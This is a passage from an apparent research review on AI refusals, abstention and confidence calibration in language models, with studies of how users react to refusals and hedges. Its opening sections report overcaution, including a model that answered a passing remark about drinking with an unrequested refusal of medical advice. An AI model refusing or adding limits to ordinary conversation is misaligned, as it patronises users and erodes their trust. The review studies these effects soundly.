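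Survey participants read accounts of refusals and rated the refusals' psychological effect on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Professionals' ratings averaged 4.07 and users' averaged 3.64. Across both groups, the average was 3.49 for the hours after the refusal and 4.07 for the longer term. These figures are close to the middle of the scale, even though the accounts came mostly from news reports and Reddit, where bad experiences are over-represented. The survey therefore gives little support to the idea that such refusals usually do serious harm.

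One man interviewed had mentioned to the model that a single drink now made him tired, which it hadn't when he was young. He hadn't asked for medical advice, but the model replied that it could not give any and that he should see a doctor. He felt patronised, and he began to wonder what would happen to the personal things he had told it, because the system no longer seemed to be on his side. This was a loss of trust in the full sense, since he doubted whether the system and the people behind it meant him well.

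A woman who confided in ChatGPT after a parent's death described feeling ashamed when it told her she had raised something inappropriate. She still preferred blunt refusals to gentle changes of subject, because she could recognise them. She thought the gentle ones seemed kinder to newcomers, but over time they were "camouflaged" and spoiled the voice she had come to rely on. Hers is one opinion, but it suggests that an evasive reply could please users in a single session yet reduce their trust over a year. She also liked the wording used by the companion app Replika, which apologises that it is "still learning how to talk about this topic". This avoids blaming the user, though it would be untrue if the company had simply barred the subject.

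Users' reactions varied. One continued the conversation with Google's Gemini after ChatGPT refused. Another accepted that the refusal was meant as a safety measure but still felt that nobody could help him. A third felt angry and sad, as if he were losing a friend, when ChatGPT told him to seek help. He later said it "did the right thing", and noted that he lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre.

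The professionals generally supported referring people to human care because they thought an unpredictable answer in a crisis was the greater risk. One warned that a crisis number on its own could make a person feel that the AI was hanging up on them. Another said that when she has to break a client's confidentiality because of a suicide risk, the client is often upset and may vow to tell her nothing more, but she can work to repair the relationship afterwards. She doubted that an AI could do the same. Tang and colleagues do not claim to show how common any of these reactions is, and they could not do so with only six users, all of them American volunteers.

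### Why satisfaction is a poor stand-in for trust

The man who changed his mind would have given ChatGPT a very low satisfaction score on the day and perhaps a high one some months later. Satisfaction measures whether a reply pleased someone. Trust, in Lee and See's sense, also concerns future replies. Raees and Papangelis describe trust as a broad impression of a system, which a rating of one reply cannot measure.

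Nahar and colleagues found that satisfaction with abstentions was close to the bottom of the scale, but ratings of the whole system did not change. Those overall ratings measure more than trust. Participants answered all 13 items in much the same way, so the researchers averaged "trustworthy" and "reliable" with "likable" and "pleasant".

Even a perfect measure of trust wouldn't establish whether that trust is well calibrated, because users might mistakenly trust a system a great deal after an evasive, agreeable reply. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) also points out that records of real conversations document what users say next but leave their private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved. If the tenant stops typing after the system abstains, the council can't tell from its log whether she phoned a benefits officer or guessed.

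### Do refusals improve the calibration of trust?

Another result from Nahar and colleagues comes closest to testing Codreanu's hypothesis. If people take abstentions as a sign of care, they should think better of the answers a system does give. But participants rated the answers as equally accurate whether the system never abstained, abstained twice or abstained four times. They also did not think that the abstaining systems sounded more confident in their answers. They seem to have seen each abstention as irrelevant to the other 17 questions.

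This is only partial evidence against the hypothesis. Codreanu's prediction is about refusals of harmful requests, and the experiment included none. People may draw different conclusions from an abstention, which is a sign of what a system knows, than from a refusal to falsify a form, which is a sign of the rules it follows. The session also lasted only about 17 minutes, and trust may take weeks of use to develop.

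A third reason is that exactly half of the answers were false in every group, so the systems that abstained were no more accurate when they did answer than the system that always answered. Participants were therefore right not to believe them more. The experiment shows that people don't automatically believe a system more because it sometimes abstains, but it didn't test whether they would learn to do so if the abstentions removed most of the errors.

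The hypothesis also has a difficulty, because a system can refuse every attempt at fraud and still be wrong about housing benefit. If its refusal to falsify the form made the tenant more confident in its figures, her trust would be higher but no better calibrated. The refusal could improve her calibration only if she drew a narrower lesson, for instance that she can rely on the assistant to keep to the council's rules. In Lee and See's terms, her trust would have to be specific to the function that the refusal gave her evidence about.

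### Does an abstention change what people do next?

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) measured behaviour instead of opinions. Its 455 participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. For each decision, they picked an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice.

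The researchers told one group that the AI would give advice only when it was likely to help. This group saw the message "No advice available" for two of the middle four decisions, while the other group received advice every time. In the last two decisions, the AI advised both groups the same way, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the option it recommended.

| Participants' view of their own financial skill | AI always advised | AI had abstained twice |
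|---|---|---|
| High (115 people) | 38.2% switched | 53.3% switched |
| Lower (340 people) | 73.4% switched | 68.1% switched |

Abstentions made people who were confident in their own judgement more willing to take later advice. Less confident people may have become slightly less willing, but that fall is small enough to be chance. The difference between the two groups' reactions is statistically significant. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this difference to mental effort. They suggest that confident people find it tiring to keep weighing their own judgement against a machine's, so abstentions give them a rest. Less confident people have to face the decision alone and may also wonder why the help has stopped.

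Part of the 15-point difference may also reflect annoyance at needless advice. Each decision had two good options. Where the first group saw no advice, the second group's AI recommended the alternative good option, whatever the participant had chosen. Someone who had already chosen well might therefore be told to switch for no benefit, which could have irritated confident participants. The researchers regard such advice as realistic because it is the kind an abstaining system would hold back.

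The experiment measures acceptance better than it measures calibration. The AI's advice was always sound, so nobody had the chance to reject a bad recommendation. Participants also gained nothing by switching from one good option to the other, although exploratory results suggest that abstentions helped the confident group accept advice that did improve their decisions.

The abstentions were also random, despite what the researchers had told participants about the AI's policy. Confident people therefore became more receptive to a system whose abstentions carried no information. If the council announced that its assistant answers only when it is sure, some tenants might follow its answers more readily, but they would be right to do so only if it abstained on the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

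To test Codreanu's hypothesis directly, researchers could give two groups the same assistant for several weeks, except that only one group's version would refuse harmful requests. They would plant known errors among its ordinary answers and count how often each group accepted the right answers and rejected the wrong ones. A third group could use a version that also abstained on the questions it was most likely to get wrong. If that group came to accept more of the remaining answers, and was justified in doing so, they would have learned something from the abstentions that nobody could learn in 17 minutes from a system that abstained at random.

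## How accurately can language models say how sure they are?

To abstain on the questions it would get wrong, an assistant needs a good estimate of how likely each answer is to be right. The tenant could use the same estimate to decide which answers to check.

*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. Suppose the council tests its assistant on questions its benefits officers have already answered. If the assistant gives 100 answers with 90 per cent confidence and 72 are right, it is overconfident by 18 percentage points.

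### Why calibration is not enough

The council could close this gap by making the assistant report 72 per cent for every answer. The assistant would then be perfectly calibrated on these questions, but the figure would not help the tenant decide which answers to check.

A more useful assistant might report 95 per cent confidence on 60 of the answers and get 57 of them right, then report 37.5 per cent on the other 40 and get 15 right. It is also calibrated, with the same total of 72 right, but 25 of its 28 errors are among the 40 answers it gave with low confidence.

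Researchers use several measures to capture these differences:

- *Expected calibration error* (ECE) groups answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps, with larger groups counting for more.
- *AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence says nothing about which answers are wrong.
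- The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and the score depends on both accuracy and confidence.

| Confidence reported | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.234 |
| 72% every time | 0 | 0.50 | 0.202 |
| 95% on 60 answers, 37.5% on 40 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.122 |

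The problem also occurs in practice. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested a simple estimator that used a model's internal activity. Its ECE was a respectable 0.10, but its AUROC was 0.55, so it was little better than chance at picking out the wrong answers.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

*Word probabilities.* An LLM writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word or part of a word, and a developer can combine these into a score for the whole answer. But a low score may only mean that the answer could be phrased in many ways. A high score can also mislead, because a model that reasons before answering has usually settled on its answer before writing it down. In Damani and colleagues' main test, this method had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.36, although it ranked right answers above wrong ones better than any other method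 they tried. Many providers keep these probabilities private.

A developer can estimate how sure a model is by asking it the same question several times and counting how often the answers match. This misses errors that the model makes every time. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 99 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, then asked each question three more times. Four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight recurred in all three extra answers.

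*Asking the model.* The simplest method is to ask for a percentage along with the answer, or to ask afterwards how likely the answer is to be true. Meyer and colleagues found that both worked better than agreement:

| Method | AUROC, DeepSeek Flash | AUROC, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage given with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| Percentage given afterwards | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.765 | 0.790 |

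With so few errors per model, these values are imprecise, and three repeats give only a coarse measure of agreement. The percentages also depend on how the confidence question is put. When the researchers reworded it, or asked for the chance of being wrong instead of right, the percentage for the same answer moved by 4 to 8 points on average. These changes alone moved between 4 and 9 per cent of answers across an 80 per cent threshold. A council that sets a threshold for answering would therefore also have to keep the wording of the confidence question the same.

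### Doubt about facts and doubt about meaning

An assistant may be unsure of the rule or of what the tenant meant. Suppose she writes that her son is "back". The chance that she means he is back for good is 60 per cent, and the assistant is 95 per cent sure of the rule for a permanent return. If its answer would be wrong for a short visit, the chance that it is right for her is 0.6 × 0.95, or 57 per cent.

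Reporting 95 per cent would ignore the ambiguity. A figure of 57 per cent would account for it, but she wouldn't learn from it that she could remove most of the doubt by saying how long he is staying. If the doubt were about the rule, she would need to ask a benefits officer instead.

Repeating a question doesn't show whether the assistant is unsure of the rule or of what "back" means. Its answers may differ for either reason. They may also agree because it assumes every time that "back" means a permanent return. One remedy would be to fix the interpretation before repeating the question, so that any remaining disagreement would be about the rule.

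Some questions have several right answers, such as which document the tenant could bring to prove her rent. Different answers to such a question are not a sign of doubt. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites MAQA, a test made of questions of this kind, as evidence that they can make uncertainty estimates less reliable. Asking the model how sure it is can also miss uncertainty. In Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle experiment, the models reported hardly any more doubt when several pieces looked alike.

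### Training a model to report its true odds

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing, as most tests do. Damani and colleagues also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, and they reduce the reward by the squared difference between that number and the 1 or 0 its answer scored.

If an answer has a true probability p of being right and the model reports q, the expected penalty is:

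p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The report q affects only the term (q − p)², which is zero when q equals p, so the best report is the true probability p. When p is 0.72, the expected penalty is 0.234 for a report of 90 per cent and 0.202 for a report of 72 per cent.

If a model honestly reports the probability p that its answer is right, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p², so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Giving a deliberately wrong answer and reporting 0 per cent would avoid the penalty but earn a reward of zero.

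Other penalties that encourage honest reports can fail here. One common alternative uses the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. With that penalty, an answer that has a 50 per cent chance of being right, and is honestly reported as such, has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer reported with 0 per cent confidence gets 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer two-thirds of the questions. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other datasets.

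| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | ECE, similar questions | AUROC, similar questions | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Reward minus squared gap | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The penalty almost eliminated miscalibration on similar questions, with little loss of accuracy. On the other datasets the model did better than the alternatives, but its confidence was still off by 21 points on average. Its AUROC was 0.69, so it gave many wrong answers higher confidence than right ones.

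Later work uses the same reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) adds confidence that the model states during its reasoning. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, write the reward in an algebraically identical form, as 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one, where p is now the reported confidence. In their tests, training with this reward reduced ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose from 34.5 to 35.8 per cent. The share of wrong answers that the model gave with more than 70 per cent confidence fell from 89 to 4 per cent.

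### How much is "very likely" worth?

Language models usually express doubt in words. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled a table of 115 phrases for degrees of certainty from psychological studies, with an average of 336 human ratings per phrase. They then calculated a second set of values for GPT-4o, chosen to best predict whether its answers to science questions were right.

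| Phrase | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| Almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |
| Very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| Likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |

A tenant who reads "very likely" as about 85 per cent could therefore be badly misled. GPT-4o may have used firmer phrases for questions that were easy for it, so "very likely" in effect marked its less reliable answers.

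The GPT-4o column, however, depends on how often the model was right, so it does not show how the model interprets these phrases and would probably change with easier or harder questions. The individual values also look unreliable. "Likely" has a value of 0, and "very likely" has the same value as "can". The researchers drew only 300 training questions from each dataset, so there were few examples of the rarer phrases. The order of the phrases is therefore better evidence of a mismatch than any single number.

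The human values still helped to distinguish right answers from wrong ones in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics, where the AUROC was 0.41, meaning that answers that sounded more confident were more likely to be wrong. Values fitted to GPT-4o raised the AUROC to about 0.6.

People also disagree about what a phrase means. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, therefore represent a hedge as a range of probabilities that different readers might infer from it. Their system estimates how confident a reply sounds, corrects that estimate using a record of right and wrong answers, and has an LLM rewrite the reply with a phrase that matches the corrected estimate. On questions similar to those in the record, this improved calibration by up to 58 per cent. But the researchers used LLMs to judge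 how confident each phrase sounds, so the tenant may read the rewritten reply differently.

### Do hedges match a model's own uncertainty?

A hedge is *faithful* if it matches how often the model gives the same answer. Faithfulness differs from calibration, which compares the model's confidence with how often its answers are correct.

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) scores how well a model's hedges match the consistency of its answers, from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the two are unrelated. Three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters scored 0.52 or 0.53. Asking them to express uncertainty raised their scores only to between 0.55 and 0.59.

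The researchers then generated ten answers to each of several thousand questions, measured how far the answers agreed, and added hedges to match the level of agreement. Training on these examples raised the scores to between 0.71 and 0.79 when the hedge was part of the sentence. Before training, one model named Bruce Beresford as the director of *Two of Us* without any hedge. After training, it answered that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley was the director. The wording is odd, but it warns readers not to rely on the name.

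Faithfulness has the same weakness as agreement among repeated answers. A model that makes the same mistake every time would faithfully call it "certain".

Guo and colleagues propose a more explicit signal for use during reasoning. They train a model to insert a marker meaning "uncertain" when a step looks unreliable, so that another program can look up the missing fact before the model commits itself. The rewards are:

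| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

If p is the chance of a right answer, the expected reward is 7p − 2 without the marker and 3.5p with it. Using the marker therefore gives the higher expected reward when p is below about 57 per cent. Changing the rewards would change this threshold.

In one test, the trained system searched documents for 88.2 per cent of its wrong answers, up from 15.1 per cent before training. A separate program that read the model's internal activity helped decide when to search, so the marker alone doesn't explain the increase. Across six datasets, the marker appeared in 58.7 per cent of wrong answers, up from 38.0 per cent, leaving 41.3 per cent unmarked.

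Accuracy on those datasets rose from 17.7 to 28.5 per cent. Some of that gain probably came from better formatting, because the share of replies that ended with a properly labelled answer rose from 59 to almost 100 per cent. The model was still wrong most of the time, so even markers placed at random would often have been attached to wrong answers.

### How well calibrated are recent models?

ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions about physical situations, calculations, the exact wording of books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103. Guessing at random among the four options and reporting 25 per cent would score 0.1875, and five models did worse than that. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was one of Google's newer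 models.

One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105, about the same as the best models. The volunteer got only 70.5 per cent of the questions right, compared with 82.7 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. At those accuracies, reporting 70.5 per cent confidence on every question would score 0.208, and reporting 82.7 per cent would score 0.143. The volunteer therefore improved on a constant figure by much more than Gemini did, which suggests a better sense of which answers were doubtful. However, this was only one person, and the impossible questions made some of the doubt easy to recognise.

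AA-Omniscience, the test on which GPT-5.5 so often answered instead of abstaining, measures whether a model abstains when unsure, while ConfidenceBench tests the confidence percentage it reports. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed the AA-Omniscience index to penalise wrong answers and reward abstaining. A model that is right as often as it is wrong scores 0.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested newer models on financial questions that required combining facts from several documents. The models either received only the relevant documents or had to find them in a larger collection. In a separate test, they read values from charts. The table compares average stated confidence with accuracy for two of the models. For the document tests, the averages are calculated from Sánchez's grouped figures.

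| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol: stated | GPT-5.6 Sol: right | Claude Fable 5: stated | Claude Fable 5: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 97.9% | 97.1% | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| Relevant documents only | 98.5% | 82.9% | 91.8% | 89.4% |
| Larger collection | 97.7% | 78.9% | 88.2% | 80.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol looks almost perfectly calibrated on the charts, but only because the confidence it usually states, about 98 per cent, happened to match its accuracy there. Fable 5's average confidence did not follow its accuracy from test to test either. It was too low on the charts and too high in the larger collection.

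Within a test, Fable 5's confidence figures were more informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's. When given only the relevant documents, Fable 5 was right 94.8 per cent of the time when it reported confidence of 90 per cent or more, and 65 per cent of the time when it reported 80 to 89 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol reported at least 90 per cent for every answer in that condition.

The document test had only 41 questions, each asked three times, and Sánchez works for a company in the field. The automatic marking also rejected some right answers because of their format, which makes models look more overconfident than they are. Sánchez first found that, across six models, 72 per cent of wrong answers in the larger collection came with at least 80 per cent confidence. Provisional re-marking reduced this to about 50 per cent. Meyer and colleagues had the same marking problem, and correcting it raised their models'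 measured accuracy by three to four points. OpenAI has since released a newer flagship, described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), so these results do not show how its latest model performs.

### Where calibration fails to transfer

Good calibration on short questions may not carry over to longer answers. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people, with a confidence figure for each claim. The model's average confidence was 92 per cent for claims that Wikipedia supported and 83 per cent for the five that Wikipedia contradicted. Five errors are too few for a reliable estimate, but a reader who checked only claims below 80 per cent would probably have missed some of the errors.

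Unsolved problems are another difficult case. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50 per cent chance of settling, and estimate its odds for each. The estimates had an AUROC of 0.714 on the 87 conjectures that remained after an audit. They therefore helped to rank the problems, but AUROC does not measure whether the model settled about 70 per cent of the conjectures to which it gave a 70 per cent chance. Choosing problems by the model's own estimates also tends to favour those on which it is too optimistic.

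The council would therefore need to test its assistant on real benefit questions, with the same documents and wording that tenants will encounter, and repeat the test when the provider changes the model. A small calibration error could matter a great deal. In the housing benefit example, answering roughly breaks even if the assistant is right 96 per cent of the time, but loses £320 on average if it is right 90 per cent of the time. In a sample of 100 answers given at 96 per cent confidence, the council should expect four errors if that figure is accurate and ten if the true figure is 90 per cent. Seven errors could easily occur in either case, so the council would need several hundred answers to tell the difference.

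## How do people respond to uncertainty signals?

Even if these tests show the council that the assistant's confidence figures are accurate, the tenant still has to notice a figure, understand it and act sensibly on it. Researchers study this by asking people how much they trust a system, counting how often they follow it, or checking whether their final answers are right. A signal can change one of these measures without changing the others.

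### Hedges in the first person

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested one of the simplest signals, a hedge at the start of a reply. Their 404 participants, all American crowd workers, answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people would find hard, and they could look things up. One group worked without AI. The other three saw replies from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four questions and wrong on four. Of these three groups, one saw no hedges, one saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") on half of the replies, and one saw impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but it seems...") on half. The researchers chose at random which replies to hedge.

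| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer was right | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Wish to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges made a statistically significant difference in every row compared with no hedges, while impersonal hedges made none that was significant. First-person hedges reduced reliance and improved accuracy, but their effect on trust was mixed. People were less keen to use the system but rated its competence and good faith about the same.

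The group without AI still did best. Its members reported basing 93 per cent of their answers on web searches, compared with 19 per cent in the group that saw unhedged replies. An AI that is wrong half the time can evidently do harm by discouraging people from looking elsewhere.

Random hedges helped even though they carry no information about which replies are wrong, partly because they made people warier of the whole system. Participants who saw first-person hedges got 73.6 per cent of questions right even when the reply had no hedge, and 75.7 per cent when it had one. The system was wrong so often that almost any extra doubt was useful.

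A more accurate system would benefit less. In an exploratory analysis, a first-person hedge lowered participants' accuracy by 3.0 percentage points when the reply was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the reply was wrong. If a is the share of hedged replies that are right, the average effect of a hedge is:

8.4 × (1 − a) − 3.0 × a

This is positive only when a is below about 0.74. For impersonal hedges, the loss was 11.7 points and the gain 15.2, so the break-even share is about 0.57. These figures are rough, and people would probably react differently to a better system. But they suggest that if the council's assistant were right nine times in ten and hedged at random, its hedges would slightly reduce tenants' accuracy. It should hedge the answers most likely to be wrong.

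### What people assume without a hedge

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers. The six experiments had 301 participants, who read questions and a model's explanations of its answers, then estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. Participants never saw the models' internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from word probabilities.

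The study defines the *calibration gap* as the difference between how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy and how well people's confidence in the model matches that accuracy. The *discrimination gap* is the difference between how well the model can tell right answers from wrong ones and how well its readers can. People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right.

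In three of the experiments, participants read explanations that combined three degrees of certainty with three lengths. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. Length can therefore act as an unintended signal of confidence. For example, a tenant may trust the council's calculation of her benefit more if it is explained in four paragraphs instead of one, even if both explanations use the same wrong figure for her rent.

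Both gaps narrowed when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, so that low-confidence answers began with doubtful language. This supports hedging more strongly than a test of random hedges could, because readers could use the wording to pick out the weaker answers.

The size of the overestimate may not carry over to everyday use. The researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, and the models got only 50 to 63 per cent of them right. Readers who expected a model to perform as well as it usually does would have overestimated it on this set. The study also mainly measured people's beliefs about the answers, so it provides less evidence about what they would do with them.

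### Overconfident and underconfident advice

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues studied what happens when a confidence signal is wrong. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants chose an answer, saw advice from a simulated AI labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their choice. The advice was right on ten puzzles. The label matched the advice on eight puzzles, with high confidence for right advice and low for wrong. It was reversed on seven and medium on the other five.

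Advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when its label was fitting, but by only 2 points when the label was reversed. The 2-point gain could be due to chance.

Overconfidence and underconfidence caused different kinds of harm. The researchers calculated an index for each, which is above 1 when harmful responses are more common than helpful ones.

| Confidence label | Giving up a right answer for wrong advice | Keeping a wrong answer despite right advice |
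|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 |

A high-confidence label on wrong advice made people more likely to abandon a right answer, though most still kept it. A low-confidence label on right advice did more damage, because people with a wrong answer usually kept it. They needed good advice, since people in a pilot study had solved only about 26 per cent of the puzzles alone. Underconfidence may therefore harm someone like the tenant, who consults the assistant because she does not know the rules.

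Medium labels were a partial compromise. They led to the fewest switches to wrong advice, and people ignored right advice much less often with them than with low labels. But only five puzzles had medium labels, and all participants saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the pattern.

The labels that fitted also separated right advice from wrong perfectly (an AUROC of 1), which no real system does. The 20-point gain is therefore closer to an upper limit than to what the council could expect.

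Participants rated advice labelled high-confidence as more useful than advice labelled low-confidence (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). Whether the label fitted the advice mattered much less (2.21 against 2.09).

### Can people learn to correct a bad signal?

A person who uses the same assistant for months might learn that when it claims 90 per cent confidence, it is right only about 70 per cent of the time. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this in *Learning to Trust* with 200 people over 50 rounds. In each round, participants saw a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's claim about which colour was most common and its confidence as a percentage. They judged whether the AI was right, were told immediately whether their judgement was correct, and earned a cent if it was. The colours were in fact equally common, so the confidence figure was the only useful clue.

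The AI was right half the time for everyone, but its confidence followed a different pattern in each of four groups.

| Pattern of confidence | Best rule for believing the AI | Correct judgements, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgements, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Below 50% | 42% | 69% |

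People corrected for overconfidence and underconfidence almost completely. In the overconfident group, participants at first believed 62 per cent of the AI's wrong claims, but only 19 per cent by the last ten rounds.

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula that converts the confidence the AI reports, c, into the accuracy a person expects, v:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

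Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly she responds to its reported confidence, c. If b is 0 and w is 1, she takes c at face value. After each round she compares her expectation, v, with the outcome, g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. She changes b in proportion to g − v, and w in proportion to (g − v) × log(c / (1 − c)). For example, if the AI is wrong after reporting 80 per cent confidence, both b and w fall, so she trusts it less in general and pays less attention to its reported confidence.

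In the overconfident group, average b fell from 0.62 to −1.9 while w rose from about 0.5 to about 2.8. These values imply that when the AI reported 80 per cent confidence, people expected it to be right about 80 per cent of the time at the start and 88 per cent at the end. When it reported 60 per cent, their expectation fell from about 70 per cent to 32 per cent. People had correctly learned to believe the AI's high figures and discount its middling ones.

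Participants often failed to learn when the signal was reversed. In that group, 44 per cent did not get above 60 per cent accuracy in the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15 per cent in each of the other groups. Those who learned ended with a clearly negative w, meaning they treated high confidence as a warning. Those who failed ended with a w of about 0. They had stopped paying attention to the confidence figure but had not learned to invert it. A mild version of this problem can occur in practice, as with GPT-4o's confident phrases on school mathematics.

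The experiment made learning unusually easy. The confidence figures separated right from wrong claims so well that an ideal judge could have scored 97 per cent, and feedback was immediate. The tenant may find out that an answer was wrong only when the council asks for its money back, and she will make fewer than 50 benefit claims. A benefits officer who sees dozens of the assistant's answers a week, and their outcomes, can learn much more easily what its confidence figures mean.

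### Percentages, shaded words and diagrams

A single percentage doesn't show which part of an answer is doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three displays that differ in how finely they divide an answer. The 192 participants, most of them graduates, answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was right on half. They could click on links in the answer or search the web. One group saw no uncertainty signal. The others saw one of these:

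- *A score for the whole answer*, which the model produced when asked and the screen showed as a bar.
- *Scores for links between claims*, in a diagram that connected the main claim to the arguments for and against it, each with its own score.
- *Shaded words*, in deeper red the lower the probability the model had given to the word.

| | No signal | Whole answer | Links between claims | Shaded words |
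|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0%* |
| Clicked a link | 55.7% | no clear change | 31.8%* | no clear change |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | no clear change | 24.7%* | no clear change |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09* | 3.96* | 4.16 |
| Final answer was right | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the group with no signal. None of the displays improved accuracy or changed people's overall trust in the system.

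Shading less probable words made people more likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When most words are unshaded, readers may assume those words have been confirmed. But word probabilities partly reflect phrasing, so a false statement in predictable wording may have little or no shading. Some participants found the shading a useful guide to what they should check, while others called it "visual noise".

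The diagram is the clearest case of a signal that reduced outside checking. People who saw it clicked fewer links, searched less and reported relying more on the AI. But they did not agree with the AI more often, so the researchers suggest they used the scores as a kind of internal check. The displays also had different layouts, and some used different methods of estimating uncertainty, so the experiment can't show whether the level of detail caused these effects.

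Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, also tested highlighted words, along with two alternatives. Their 400 participants answered two reasoning questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT) and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. One group saw the advice unchanged. A second saw it with words highlighted if the model had given them a probability below about 61 per cent, in a stronger colour if below 37 per cent. A third saw the advice with a fixed reminder to verify the information. The fourth saw reasoning that did not state the answer.

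The researchers measured discernment by dividing how often people followed helpful advice by how often they followed harmful advice. A ratio of 1 means that people couldn't tell helpful advice from harmful advice. Only the fixed reminder improved this ratio significantly, and only on the LSAT questions. Highlights and unstated answers helped people reject harmful LSAT advice, but people also tended to follow helpful advice less often. No intervention improved the ratio on the jar task.

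The result for the reminder is fragile, because its p-value is 0.04 and the researchers did not correct for the many comparisons they made. The reminder did not significantly improve people's final answers. Across all groups, participants got 36.0 per cent of the LSAT questions right alone and 46.1 per cent with advice. They would have reached 62.1 per cent if they had always kept their own answer when it was right and taken the advice when it was right.

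### Hiding the doubtful passages

A system can also remove a doubtful passage instead of marking it. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) showed 148 people AI-generated answers whose facts human annotators had labelled as reliable or doubtful. They compared an unchanged answer with four alternatives: highlighting the doubtful words, highlighting the reliable ones, replacing the doubtful words with "[..]", or making them vaguer. In the vaguer version, a doubtful claim that a man moved "to Paris in 1950" became "to another country in the 1950s".

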